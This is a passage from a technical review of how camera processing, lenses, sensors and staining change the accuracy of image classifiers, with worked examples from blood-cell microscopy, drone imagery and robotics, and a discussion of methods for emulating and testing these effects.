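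Vendors choose colour, contrast and sharpness partly by taste, but the black level is a measured property of the sensor. The high risk from black level correction therefore mainly concerns cameras that are poorly calibrated, or whose sensor's dark signal has risen with temperature. The second laboratory can check for both by taking a picture with the lamp off. It shouldn't conclude that a well-calibrated camera from another vendor would cause the same loss.

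The denoising result is also hard to interpret, because the kernel was unconstrained and the search may have changed the brightness of the whole picture. Dividing the kernel's weights by their sum after every update would prevent this and show how much of the harm comes from smoothing.

### How the step size affects the ranking

In the example above, δ had covered 99 per cent of the distance to its resting point after 20 updates. A second constant could do the same harm for the same change in the picture, but have to move by 0.1 instead of 0.01. Its loss would rise by 2δ and its penalty would be 10δ². With the same step size, 20 updates would take it only 4 per cent of the way and raise the loss by 0.008 instead of 0.2. A tester who stopped there would wrongly conclude that only the first constant was dangerous.

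If changing a constant by δ raises the loss by gδ and the squared change in the picture is kδ², a search that penalises the squared change with weight λ settles at δ = g/(2λk) and raises the loss by g²/(2λk). Changing the constant's units leaves g²/k the same, so a search that runs until it settles compares constants fairly, at least for small changes. A search that stops early favours constants with a steep slope in the units the programmer chose.

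This may have affected the published ranking. At λ = 10⁻⁵, the penalty for the black-level error on the grey picture is 0.0002, or 0.03 if the code sums the penalty over a batch of 128 such pictures. Both values are small compared with a loss that can rise by more than 2 when a confident answer becomes wrong. With such a weak penalty, the result depends largely on the number and size of the steps in the search.

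Oala and colleagues train their classifiers with Adam, a common optimiser that moves all constants about equally far per update, whatever their effect. If the search also uses Adam, the constants of every processing step will have moved by similar amounts. The table shows how much a grey pixel would change if every constant in one processing step rose by 0.01, starting from gains of 1 and leaving out batch normalisation.

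| Step | Constants that affect the pixel | Change at 0.20 (levels of 255) | Change at 0.01 (levels of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black level | 1 offset per raw pixel | 2.8 | about 30 |
| White balance | 1 gain per colour | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Colour correction | 3 matrix entries per colour | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Sharpening | 9 weights | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| Denoising | 25 weights | 13.1 | 3.4 |
| Gamma | 1 exponent | 0.4 | 0.3 |

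Denoising has the largest effect on the mid-grey pixel and black level on the dark one, and these two steps also ranked as the riskiest. They may rank highest partly because black level has a small natural scale and denoising has many weights. The table doesn't prove this, since a real search doesn't move every constant in the same direction. An easy check is to divide each constant by its plausible range before the search and see whether the ranking stays the same.

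### When the search finds nothing

A search that fails to reduce accuracy doesn't show that the classifier is safe, because gradients describe only what happens close to the current settings. Accuracy may be flat around the default and then drop abruptly, as Liu and colleagues saw when they varied contrast for their robot models. The gradient at the default may not be enough to predict such a drop. The search also never reaches most of the twelve textbook pipelines, including the one that harmed the blood-cell classifier most.

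The search also looks for settings that raise the loss, which may not increase the number of errors. If a cell is already misclassified and the probability of its correct label falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss for that cell rises by 4.6 but the number of errors stays the same. A fall from 0.51 to 0.49 for another cell adds only 0.04 to the loss, but may turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Most of the search can therefore go toward raising the loss on cells that are already misclassified. Limiting how much each cell can add to the loss would help, as would starting the search from several different settings.

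A successful search is much easier to interpret than a failed one. The tester can process the images with the harmful settings, count the errors and look at the pictures. The only remaining question is whether a camera would ever use such settings.

### Bounds, random settings and scans

The most direct way to answer that question is to fit the data model to several real cameras and keep the search within the range of their constants. Every fit has to use the same convention for dividing colour processing between the gains and the matrix, or the constants won't be comparable. A small sample of cameras can also miss the extremes. If five cameras are a random sample of the market, a sixth has a one-in-three chance of falling outside their range on any given constant. With 19 cameras, the chance for the next one is still one in ten.

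Liu and colleagues show how to build such limits into the model, though they use them for training rather than for a harmful search. Their network outputs an unrestricted number for each setting, passes most of these numbers through tanh, which keeps them between −1 and 1, and multiplies each result by the maximum chosen for that setting. Exposure can change by a factor of up to 64 in either direction, and the off-diagonal entries of the colour matrix stay between −0.25 and 0.25. The white-balance gains can only change relative to one another, so white balance can't be used to adjust exposure. The designers chose these limits themselves, and a factor of 64 is far more than the difference between two properly adjusted microscopes. A tester could use the same method with limits from fitted cameras.

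Limiting each setting to a realistic range still allows combinations that no vendor uses, such as the strongest sharpening from one camera with the weakest denoising from another. Searching only mixtures of the fitted cameras' settings would avoid most of these combinations but also exclude new ones that a future camera might use.

The tester can judge how much the gradients help by comparing the gradient search with a random search that uses about as much computing time. The program draws settings at random from the same range, measures accuracy at each one and records the worst. If the worst random setting does as much harm as the one found by the gradient search, the gradients have added little. If 300 random settings cause no failure, the tester can also be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of settings in the range do, weighted by the distribution from which the program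 drew them. A gradient search that finds no failure provides no such bound. However, random draws can easily miss a rare harmful combination of the 78 constants, and gradients are most useful for finding such combinations.

One-parameter scans, like those of Liu and colleagues, are simpler still. They show where performance begins to fall and whether it falls equally in both directions. Some of the robot models, which also predict future video frames, did better with warmer pictures than with cooler ones. A gradient at the default setting would have shown only which direction was worse at the start, not how large a shift the robot could tolerate in either direction.

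Scans need no gradients, and they take little compute with a small classifier. Trying 20 values for each of 78 constants takes 1,560 runs through the test images. But scans miss harmful combinations such as ma,s,me. A sensible order would be to scan each constant first, then use random settings and a gradient search to look for harmful combinations within the limits the scans suggest.

### Stating an operating range

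Oala and colleagues propose using the results to write a "forensic signature" that a classifier's developer would supply when licensing it to another party. The signature would list which processing settings the licensee can change safely and which it should leave alone. They point out that makers of medical software and autonomous vehicles already have to specify the limits within which their products work.

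A ranking of risky steps isn't enough for this, because the buyer needs numbers. Suppose the first laboratory's classifier has an accuracy of 0.82 with its usual processing, and the laboratory decides that 0.80 is the lowest acceptable value. It scans three constants, then searches for harmful combinations and narrows the limits until neither random settings nor the gradient search can push accuracy below 0.80. The result might look like this, with invented figures:

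| Setting | Acceptable when changed alone | Acceptable in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Black-level error | −0.006 to 0.003 | −0.004 to 0.002 |
| Gamma | 1.9 to 2.7 | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| Red gain relative to green | −20% to +12% | −15% to +8% |

The last column gives the operating range. The second laboratory fits the same model to its own camera and checks whether the fitted constants fall within that range. If the red gain is too high, the laboratory may be able to change the white balance in the camera's software before processing any samples.

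The limits should be somewhat narrower than the scan suggests, because 940 test images can't show exactly where accuracy crosses 0.80. The laboratory should also run the final check on images it didn't use for the search, and repeat it for each important cell type.

Such a range applies to one trained classifier, because retraining it, even on the same images, can change which settings it handles well. The range also covers only processing that the processing model can represent. For example, if the second camera brightens dark areas separately, it could match all the stated constants and still produce pictures that the first laboratory never tested.

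### Training the processing with the classifier

The same gradients can improve the processing instead of damaging it. Oala and colleagues started from standard settings and trained a "learned" and a "frozen" version, each with dim and with bright raw images. In the learned version, each update changed both the classifier's weights and the data model's constants to reduce the loss. In the frozen version, each update changed only the classifier's weights.

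| Task | Raw images | Learned processing | Frozen processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells (accuracy) | Dim | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Blood cells (accuracy) | Bright | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Cars (IoU) | Dim | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Cars (IoU) | Bright | 0.74 | 0.71 |

These figures, including the gain of 21 points for dim cells, are averages over the training steps as well as over the cross-validation runs, so they measure how quickly and steadily the classifier learned rather than its final accuracy. For example, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.15 for the first 40 per cent of training and 0.80 for the rest averages 0.54. It ends up more accurate than one that stays near 0.75 throughout, despite its lower average. In the experiment with the twelve pipelines, classifiers with fixed processing reached an accuracy of 0.82 after 100 epochs, so freezing the processing evidently doesn't prevent good final accuracy.

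Faster and steadier training is still useful, especially when images or computing time are scarce. The learned version's accuracy was up to 25 points higher during the first 60 epochs, and it varied less. The plotted curves have about 24 updates per epoch, but the published batch size of 128 would give six. Anyone repeating the comparison should check the batch size, because it affects the speed of learning.

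The learned processing produced visible artefacts, and the frozen version arguably looked cleaner to a person. Oala and colleagues suggest that the constantly changing pictures may have helped in the same way as random variations in the training images. An easy test would be to freeze the final learned settings and train a new classifier with them. If it learned just as fast, the benefit would come from the settings themselves and not from the changing pictures.

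Another of their results suggests a different explanation. A classifier given demosaiced raw images, without any of the later steps, also averaged 0.75 on the blood cells. The standard settings may have been a bad starting point for dim images, and learning may have helped mainly by moving away from those settings.

For the cars, the gain was zero in dim light and three points in bright light, less than the spread between runs and training steps. Oala and colleagues think the pictures may have been too coarse for better processing to matter.

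### Later systems with trained processing

Newer work reports final results, with smaller gains in good light and larger gains in the dark. *Dark-ISP* (Guo, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained colour and tone steps through the loss of an object detector. One matrix, which adapts to the picture, balances white, merges the two green channels and corrects colour, and a combination of polynomial curves sets the tones. Detectors are usually scored by mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed objects and false alarms. On 430 dark test photographs from a Canon camera, the trained processing scored 64.9 with a small detector and 70.4 with a larger one, compared with 63.6 and 67.3 for an ordinary ISP working from the same raw data.

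The ordinary ISP also matched or beat most of the other trainable methods in that comparison, so training the processing does not guarantee an improvement. In a separate comparison of tone steps, much of the gain came from simply making the fixed gamma correction learnable, which raised the larger detector's score from 66.4 to 68.0. The full set of curves reached 70.4.

Liu and colleagues left the robot's control model unchanged and trained only the image processing in front of it, searching for settings that help the model rather than harm it. On four tasks in normal light, a real two-armed robot succeeded in 75.0 per cent of attempts with the trained processing and 76.5 per cent with the default. In low light, it succeeded in 66.5 per cent with the trained processing and none with the default. The system also merges six raw frames to reduce noise, so the learned settings may not account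 for the whole gain. This approach is more attractive for a laboratory that has a validated classifier and doesn't want to retrain it, if the new camera gives access to raw images and the laboratory has labelled examples from it.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of fixed and trained processing in *UniISP*, a system unrelated to the similarly named network that imitates five phones. They trained a neural ISP to produce pictures that look good to people and help a detector. Training it jointly with the detector raised mAP by at most 0.3 points in normal light, about two in overexposed pictures and more than four in artificially darkened ones, compared with the same network without joint training. On real dark photographs, the gain was between 6.6 and 9.4 points, depending on the detector. But the version without joint training had learned its processing from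 a Huawei phone, and the test pictures came from Nikon and Canon cameras. Some of the improvement may therefore come from adapting to a new camera, which training on ordinary pictures from that camera might also have achieved.

Joint training can make a system depend on the camera it learned from. When Li and colleagues trained UniISP on photographs from a Sony camera and tested it on photographs from a Nikon, it scored 32.1, compared with 38.4 when it was trained on the Nikon's own photographs. They call the score of 32.1 reasonable, but a detector trained on the Nikon's raw images without any learned ISP scored 34.2.

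The loss of 6.3 points doesn't show that learned processing transfers worse than ordinary processing, because the Sony and Nikon photographs also differ in their scenes, and the detector, like the processing, was trained only on Sony photographs. A fair comparison would train a detector on ordinarily processed Sony photographs and test it on ordinarily processed Nikon ones. If that detector lost fewer than 6.3 points, joint training would be part of the cause.

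The result also limits what a laboratory can gain by supplying its learned processing along with its classifier. The second laboratory could then feed in raw images and bypass its own vendor's ISP, as happened with the Nikon, but those images would still come from a different sensor and lens.

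## What in the sensor and the optics does the model leave out?

Emulation applies the second camera's processing P′ to a raw image x from the first camera. The second camera would produce P′(x′), where x′ is the raw image that its own lens and sensor record of the same cell. A test on P′(x) therefore leaves out every difference between x and x′, including differences in noise, blur and the sensor's response to colour.

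Oala and colleagues list factors that their data models can't yet capture. For the microscope, they name the colour filters, the point-spread function and mechanical drift. For the drone, they name the lens, its f-number (the focal length divided by the width of the opening), the size of the point-spread function, the ISO setting and the gain applied to pixel values.

The processing also depends on the sensor. *Semi-Supervised Raw-to-Raw Mapping* (2021) notes that vendors calibrate parts of an ISP for one sensor's colour space. Suppose the second camera's sensor records clear glass as 0.28, 0.40 and 0.20 in red, green and blue, and its gains of 0.714, 0.5 and 1 turn this into a neutral 0.20 in every channel. If the first camera's sensor records the same glass as 0.24, 0.40 and 0.26, those gains give 0.17, 0.20 and 0.26, which is bluish. The colour matrix from the four-patch example would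 make it bluer, at 0.15, 0.19 and 0.29.

Neither camera would give the glass this tint, so a classifier that fails on it has failed on an artefact of the test. Before applying P′, the tester should subtract the first camera's black level and rescale its channels to match the second sensor's response to grey. Denoising is harder to correct. If the second vendor chose a strong denoiser for a noisy sensor, applying it to cleaner raw images gives smoother pictures than the second camera produces.

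### Noise

Because photons arrive at random, the number of electrons a pixel collects has a standard deviation equal to the square root of its mean. For a mean of 10,000 electrons, the standard deviation is 100.

If the second microscope collects a quarter of the light, the tester might divide the first microscope's values by four. This gives a mean of 2,500 and a spread of 25. A real signal of 2,500 electrons has a spread of 50, so the emulated picture has half the noise it should.

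The tester can add the missing noise. The variances (squared spreads) of independent errors add, so this noise needs a variance of 50² − 25² = 1,875, or a spread of about 43. A more exact method, called thinning, is to keep each recorded electron with a probability of one quarter and discard the others, which gives the same distribution as a real signal of 2,500 electrons.

Brightening a dim image doesn't reproduce the noise of a longer exposure. Multiplying a signal of 2,500 electrons by four gives a mean of 10,000 and a spread of 200, twice what it should be. The error in each pixel is unknown, so it can't be subtracted. A denoiser can average neighbouring pixels, but this blurs detail and leaves errors that neighbours share. The first laboratory can avoid the problem when it records its images, because a blood smear doesn't move. Adding four exposures of 2,500 electrons each gives 10,000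 with the correct spread of 100, apart from the noise of the electronics.

Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, tested thinning on a program that detects people in raw photographs. Oala is one of the co-authors. They first convert each pixel value y into electrons x using

y = gx + b + ε,

where g is the gain, b the black level and ε the noise of the readout electronics. They then thin the electrons and convert them back.

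Pais and colleagues checked the method by thinning images of brightly lit people to match real images of dimly lit people of similar size, in three runs of 500 pairs. The detector's overall score on the thinned images agreed with its score on the real dark ones to within the variation between runs. Scaling down the brightness alone didn't produce this agreement. Neither method matched the real images when the predicted and labelled boxes had to overlap by 80 per cent. The researchers suggest that people may have drawn the boxes less accurately on the dark images.

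Three runs can't rule out a small difference. All the photographs came from one model of Sony camera, so the experiment supports emulating less light on the same sensor, which is easier than emulating a different one.

Pais and colleagues also show why such emulation is useful. Their detector seemed to work equally well at all light levels on the real test images, but fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in those images had an average signal below 100 electrons. When they darkened 500 well-lit examples step by step, the score fell from 30 per cent at 1,000 electrons to 10 per cent or less at 10, and the detector found nobody below 3.5 electrons. In this experiment they did not raise the gain to compensate, so the images became darker as well as noisier.

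A different sensor needs its own noise calibration, and the simple formula doesn't suit every sensor. *SNIC* (2025) found it accurate for Sony sensors. For iPhone sensors, replacing the formula's constant noise term with noise from pictures taken in darkness gave a better match. *Physics-Guided Rectified Flow for Low-light RAW Image Enhancement* (2025) adds that pixels on the same sensor differ, which a single calibration for the whole sensor doesn't capture.

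According to *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026), an accurate calibration for low light has to account for the exposure time, sensor temperature, aperture, lens and filter, as well as the ISO setting. It also has to include banding and other patterns that the simple formula leaves out. An ordinary microscope for stained slides usually has plenty of light, so the simple formula may well be good enough for blood cells.

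### Blur

A tester can imitate a lens with a wider point-spread function by blurring the first camera's raw image. If both point-spread functions are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2.5 pixels, the extra blur needs a standard deviation of 2 pixels, because the variances add (1.5² + 2² = 2.5²).

The lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, whereas the tester blurs an image that already contains noise. This extra blur smooths the noise away, so the tester has to add new noise afterwards. The denoising kernel in the model of Oala and colleagues could imitate a slight extra blur, but it would also smooth the noise away.

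Sharpening can only partly undo a lens's blur. A lens that spreads each point of light into a spot with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels reduces the contrast of stripes four pixels apart to about 6 per cent of its original value. Restoring the contrast means multiplying that part of the signal by 16, which also multiplies its noise by 16.

Processing cannot restore detail that was too fine for the microscope to record. The finest stripes a microscope can record are roughly λ/(NA₁ + NA₂) apart, where λ is the wavelength and the two numerical apertures describe how wide a cone of light the objective and the condenser handle. For green light at 525 nanometres and the apertures of 0.95 and 0.55 that Oala and colleagues used, the limit is 350 nanometres. Many laboratories examine blood smears with an oil-immersion objective, and with apertures of 1.25 and 0.9 the limit would be about 245 nanometres.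 The published raw images contain no information about stripes between about 245 and 350 nanometres apart, so no processing of them can show how a classifier would respond to such detail.

A neural network could fill in plausible detail, but whether sharper granules help or confuse the classifier would then depend on the granules the network generated.

Real lens blur is also more complicated than a bell-shaped spot. Its shape varies with colour, and it usually gets worse towards the edge of the field. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) blurred ImageNet pictures with realistic spots calculated from optics and compared the results with blur from simple disks of matching strength. Classifiers' performance varied with the shape of the spot, so a test with one kind of blur can't replace tests with the others. Training on pictures blurred with randomly chosen realistic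 spots improved performance by an average of 6.8 per cent across many kinds of corruption.

ImageNet pictures already contain the blur of an unknown lens and the sharpening of an unknown camera, so these tests don't reproduce any particular lens. *Towards Universal Computational Aberration Correction in Photographic Cameras* (2026) mentions a later benchmark, LensCorruptions, which uses the designs of 100 real lenses. It also notes that programs trained to correct the faults of one lens do poorly on others.

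### Colour

For each colour channel c, the sensor adds up the light over all wavelengths:

I_c = ∫ S_c(λ) R(λ) L(λ) dλ.

L is the spectrum of the lamp, R is the share of light the object reflects at each wavelength, and S_c is the spectral sensitivity of the channel. Each pixel reduces a spectrum to one number, or three after demosaicing. Two spectra can give the same three numbers on one sensor and different numbers on another.

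Suppose light arrives in four narrow bands, at 450, 525, 580 and 620 nanometres. The first sensor measures 450 as blue, 525 as green and 620 as red, and does not detect 580. Oala and colleagues used blue, green and red filters at these wavelengths, though real filters let through a range around each. The second sensor has broader filters, so half the light at 580 nanometres counts towards green and half towards red.

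| | 450 nm | 525 nm | 580 nm | 620 nm | First sensor (red, green, blue) | Second sensor (red, green, blue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 |
| Spectrum 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 |

A 3×3 matrix that converts the first sensor's colours into the second's receives 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 in both cases, so it must give the same output for both. The best compromise is 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, which is wrong by 0.1 in red and green each time. A tone curve, a lookup table or any other function that works on one pixel at a time must also give the same output for both. A neural network that also uses the surrounding pixels may estimate which spectrum is more likely, but it can't measure the difference.

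A matrix can convert the first sensor's readings into the second's exactly for every spectrum only if each of the second sensor's sensitivity curves is a weighted sum of the first sensor's curves. Sensors from different vendors rarely meet this condition. Each usually records some differences between spectra that the other misses, so neither is simply better at recording colour, although one can be better on noise.

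Rescaling the three exposures behind the published blood cell images to imitate a Bayer sensor also can't add wavelengths that the original filters blocked.

The problem may be mild within a single laboratory's slides. The usual blood stains contain two main dyes, azure B and eosin Y, so the colour of a spot depends mostly on how much of each it contains. Three measurements are normally enough to determine two amounts. A conversion fitted to stained cells could then work well on such cells, even though it would fail for arbitrary spectra. It would need refitting for a different stain, or for a different lamp, since L appears in the same integral.

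### Pixels, uneven light and focus

The colour mosaic makes it hard to imitate a larger pixel by adding up the measurements of the small pixels it would cover. A pixel twice as wide covers one red, two green and one blue measurement. To imitate a large red pixel, the tester would need the red light at all four positions, but the sensor measured it at only one. The gaps hardly matter if the new pixels are ten or twenty times as wide, because each then covers many measurements of every colour.

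Simulating smaller pixels would require detail that the first sensor didn't record. Detail that is too fine for the sensor can also be recorded as a coarser pattern. For example, stripes 1.5 pixels apart produce the same readings as stripes 3 pixels apart, so the raw image doesn't show which of them the lens projected.

Vignetting is the loss of light towards the edge of the field. Cameras correct it by brightening the edges, which also amplifies the noise. If a corner receives 40 per cent of the light that the centre does, its signal is 4,000 electrons instead of 10,000, with a spread of 63 instead of 100. Dividing by 0.4 restores the brightness but raises the spread to 158. A tester can imitate this by randomly removing electrons and brightening the result, but has to know where in the field each cell was, which a cropped picture of one cell doesn't show.

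Focus is harder to imitate because it depends on depth. At a numerical aperture of 0.95, only a layer less than a micrometre thick is in sharp focus, and a cell on a slide can be thicker than that. Oala and colleagues set the focus automatically by maximising the variation between pixel values. A microscope that focused slightly higher or lower would blur some parts of the cell and sharpen others. This effect can't be calculated from a single image, because the image doesn't record the height of each part of the cell. The first laboratory could instead record each cell at several focus settings.

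### Staining is not part of the camera

Oala and colleagues call stain intensity a key source of variation between laboratories. The stain is part of the sample, but its effect on an image can look exactly like a change in processing.

Adding dye to a specimen can change its image in the same way as lowering gamma. Each layer of dye absorbs the same proportion of the light that reaches it. If a nucleus transmits 30 per cent of the light at some wavelength, 10 per cent more of the same dye reduces this to 0.30^1.1, or about 27 per cent. The clear glass still transmits 100 per cent. With a gamma of 2.2, the nucleus falls from level 148 to level 140 out of 255. Changing gamma to 2.0 without changing the stain also gives 140, because 1.1/2.2 equals 1/2.0. The two changes match at every pixel if all parts of the cell take up 10 per cent more dye, each channel covers a narrow band of wavelengths,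 and the colour matrix doesn't mix the channels.

If a laboratory compared finished pictures of its own slides with the first laboratory's pictures, it could mistake a stronger stain for a different gamma. Fitting the processing to pairs of raw and finished images from the same exposure avoids this, because the stain affects both images in a pair. To compare the lenses and sensors as well, the two laboratories have to photograph the same slides.

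### Models that include the lens and the sensor

Researchers have also modelled what happens before a camera records the raw image. Aversa, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Data-centric AI workflow based on compressed raw images*, turned 480 raw drone images of cars into the raw images that a satellite would record from 600 kilometres up. Their program blurs each image with the satellite's calculated point-spread function, adds motion blur, reduces the light, and merges pixels to match the satellite's coarser grid. These steps smooth the noise and make neighbouring pixels depend on each other, so the program then replaces the noise with noise from a calibrated sensor model.

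The drone flew at 250 metres and recorded far more detail than the satellite would. Aversa and colleagues require the source images to come from a better instrument than the one being emulated, and some images are too poor to convert.

Aversa and colleagues trained a new network for each combination of settings and found, for example, that the networks marked cars more accurately when the satellite's mirror was larger. These results help an engineer choose a mirror, but they don't show how a network trained for one satellite performs on pictures from another. The paper also reports no comparison with real satellite photographs.

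Two other projects made the lens differentiable. Tseng, Mosleh and colleagues (2021), in *Differentiable Compound Optics and Processing Pipeline Optimization for End-to-end Camera Design*, used commercial software to trace light through about 55,000 variations of a lens. They then trained a neural network to predict the point-spread function and vignetting at 13 distances from the centre of the picture. A sensor model, an ISP and an object detector follow, and gradients can flow back through the whole chain to the shape of the lens.

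Côté, Mannan and colleagues (2022), in *The Differentiable Lens*, instead trace the rays with exact formulas, so they need no training for each type of lens. They designed a simple two-element lens and a detector together for road scenes. The lens's average spot was 136 micrometres wide, compared with 80 for the conventional design, yet the detector's score rose from 30.3 to 32.0. The new lens was blurrier in the corners but sharper where most objects appear. Average sharpness alone would have predicted the wrong result, so a test of a new lens has to include how the blur varies across the picture.

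Both projects aim to design lenses, but the same gradients could help a tester find lens faults that harm an existing classifier. The tester would have to know the lens design or measure the lens's point-spread function, as Oala and colleagues did with tiny spheres.

The source images also limit these models. Côté and colleagues say that their photographs must be clearly better than those the simulated lens would produce, so they simulate only simple lenses with strong faults. A well-corrected microscope objective would change such photographs too little to study. Tseng, Mosleh and colleagues treat everything in the scene as being in focus, which suits distant cars better than cells under a microscope. They also expand the three colours of an ordinary picture into 50 wavelength bands by drawing a smooth curve through them. Two spectra with the same three values would get the same curve, so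 this method would not recover the difference between spectrum 1 and spectrum 2 in the table.

Abeysekera, Kuang and Ooi start from the full spectrum instead in *Comprehensive Modeling of Camera Spectral and Color Behavior* (2025). They photograph a colour chart under a lamp with a known, adjustable spectrum and estimate the camera's sensitivity curves, using the curves of 126 known cameras as a guide. Two further functions describe how the camera adjusts colours and brightness. On a Logitech webcam, the predicted pixel values followed the measured ones well except near black and white, where they scattered more widely. The model leaves out noise and vignetting.

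Such a model could predict both rows of the table correctly, but only if the tester supplies the spectra, which an ordinary raw image doesn't contain. The microscope that Oala and colleagues used could come closer than most to recording them, because it takes a separate exposure through each filter. Adding a few filters, including one near 580 nanometres, would reveal differences that don't show up in three colours.

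### Translating one sensor's raw images into another's

If both laboratories can save raw images, a neural network can learn to turn x into an estimate of x′. The tester then passes this estimate through P′. Together, these two steps account for both the sensor and the processing. *RAW-Adapter* uses this approach to test computer vision models, translating raw photographs from a Nikon camera into imitations of photographs from an iPhone X and a Samsung Galaxy S9.

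*Rawformer* (2024) learns from unpaired images, so the two cameras don't have to photograph the same scenes. It takes 26 milliseconds per image on a GPU, or about a second on a CPU. That may be too slow for a live preview on a phone, but it is fast enough for testing.

Training a separate network for each translation from one camera to another becomes impractical with many cameras, since five cameras already need 20 networks. In *MERIT*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a single network for three phones and two larger cameras, using 519 unpaired raw images. To imitate each sensor's noise, they find flat patches in the translated image and measure how pixel variance depends on brightness. They penalise any difference from the same measurement on the target camera's real images. They report a 5.56-decibel improvement over earlier models, which nearly halves the typical error.

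The limits above also apply to the translation. If the target sensor has less noise, the network has to denoise the image, with the usual loss of detail. Huang and colleagues' penalty depends only on the amount of noise at each brightness, so it wouldn't penalize noise with the right strength but the wrong pattern. If two spectra produce the same response in the first sensor, the network has to guess from the context. Its output isn't a measurement, so the resulting pictures aren't physically faithful.

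Unpaired training carries an extra risk in microscopy. The network learns to make the first laboratory's images look like the second's overall, so if the second laboratory stains its slides more strongly, the network may also learn to darken the nuclei. If a classifier then did worse on the translated images, nobody could tell whether the camera, the stain or both were responsible. Here too, the laboratories should photograph the same slides, even if they don't match the images cell by cell.

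### Training a detector for many sensors

Another option is to build a task model that tolerates different sensors. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *RAWild*, first tested an object detector trained directly on raw images. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they shifted the colour of the light, the exposure or the number of brightness levels away from the training conditions. They then added a small network that adjusts each raw image before detection. It uses the distribution of pixel values to set a tone curve for each colour and a coarse grid of 3×3 colour matrices that can vary across the picture.

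Liu, Chang and colleagues trained and tested the system on mixtures of real photographs from different sensors. On a mixture of two datasets it scored 68.7 out of 100, compared with 66.6 for the best alternative. On a more varied collection it scored 35.3, compared with 26.0. Each mixture used the same datasets for training and testing, so these scores don't show how well the detector would work with a sensor absent from its training data. They note that labelled raw images from many sensors are still scarce.

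To get more variety, they also simulated new sensors by generating sensitivity curves similar in shape to those of 28 real cameras. They calculated how each simulated sensor would record the 24 patches of a colour chart, fitted a 3×3 matrix to those patches, and used it to convert real raw images into the new sensor's colours. They also varied the lamp's colour, the exposure, the black level and the number of brightness levels.

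The matrix has the limitation shown in the table, and the simulation doesn't change blur or pixel size. It also adds no photon noise when it darkens an image. The exposure can fall to an eighth of the original, which scales a signal of 10,000 electrons with a standard deviation of 100 down to 1,250 electrons with a standard deviation of 12.5. A real signal of 1,250 electrons has a standard deviation of about 35, so the darkest simulated images have about a third of the photon noise of real ones.

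## How much of the difference between real devices comes from processing?

A test that emulates another camera's processing measures only part of the accuracy a classifier would lose on the real camera. If most of the loss comes from the lens and sensor, a classifier could pass the test and still fail on the real device. Two laboratories could measure each part directly, but nobody appears to have published the complete experiment.

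### Four versions of the same cells

Suppose laboratories A and B photograph the same 1,000 stained cells, each with its own microscope, and save both the raw and the finished images. They use some other slides to fit a model of B's processing. A's classifier, which learned from A's finished images of different cells, then sorts four versions of every cell. The accuracies here are invented:

| Version | Raw image | Processing | Accuracy |
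|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A's | A's own | 0.82 |
| 2 | A's | Model of B's | 0.79 |
| 3 | B's | Model of B's | 0.73 |
| 4 | B's | B's own | 0.74 |

Versions 1 and 2 start from the same raw images, so the loss of 3 points between them comes from processing. Versions 2 and 3 share their processing, so the next 6 points come from the hardware. Versions 3 and 4 differ only in whether the model or the real camera did the processing. The difference of −1 point is the emulation error, which here makes B's pictures look slightly harder than they are. If s₁ to s₄ are the four accuracies, the total loss is

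s₁ − s₄ = (s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + (s₃ − s₄),

or 0.08 = 0.03 + 0.06 − 0.01. Emulation alone would have led the second laboratory to expect an accuracy of 0.79, when its own microscope gives 0.74.

The −1 point difference measures the model's error only on B's raw images. The error could be larger on A's raw images, which may contain colours missing from the data used to fit the model, and that error would be counted as an effect of processing. Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in this difference, so the laboratories should compare versions 3 and 4 cell by cell.

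They should also photograph each cell twice with A's microscope, because noise and focus vary between shots and can change some answers even when the device stays the same. If 10 per cent of the answers change between versions 1 and 2, the standard error of the 3-point processing loss is about 1 point with 1,000 cells, but about 3 points, as large as the loss itself, with 100 cells.

### When processing cancels a hardware difference

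A fifth version would pass B's raw images through a model of A's processing. Suppose the classifier's accuracy on this version is 0.70. Changing the hardware first then lowers accuracy by 12 points, and switching to B's own processing raises it by 4. Changing the processing first lowers accuracy by 3 points, and changing the hardware lowers it by another 5 (leaving out the emulation error). Switching to B's processing therefore either lowers accuracy by 3 points or raises it by 4, depending on the order of the changes.

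This can easily happen because vendors tune each ISP to its own sensor, and rescaling A's channels beforehand corrects only part of the mismatch. Averaging the two orders would give a gain of half a point and hide both effects, so reporting all five accuracies is better.

"Hardware" here means everything that happens before the camera saves the raw image, including some software, such as automatic exposure. In *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues photographed 2,000 pictures under different lighting and camera settings. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), the settings combine three sensitivities, three shutter speeds and three apertures. The brightest of the 27 combinations gives a signal about 160,000 times as strong as the darkest, as long as the sensor doesn't saturate. Baek, Park and colleagues found that choosing good settings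 let a small classifier perform about as well as much larger ones. Two cameras with identical sensors could therefore produce different results because they set exposure differently, and no model of the later processing would capture this.

The laboratories can divide the hardware effect further by mounting both cameras in turn on the same microscope. The lamp and objective then stay the same, so most of the remaining hardware difference comes from the sensor.

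### Nine phones

Kim and colleagues collected most of what this experiment needs. They put nine phones, three each from Samsung, LG and Google, on a tripod in a dark room and photographed images shown on a monitor, saving both the raw files and each phone's finished pictures. They then trained a classifier on one phone's finished pictures and tested it on those of the other eight, which compares version 1 with version 4.

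The average loss in accuracy was 19.4%. It ranged from 1.0%, for a classifier trained on the Pixel 2 and tested on the Pixel 5, to 50.7%, for one trained on the Galaxy S9 and tested on the Galaxy S22. These percentages are probably relative, because elsewhere Kim and colleagues describe a rise in accuracy from 61.17% to 64.71% as an improvement of 5.8%. If so, a classifier with 65% accuracy would lose about 13 percentage points on average.

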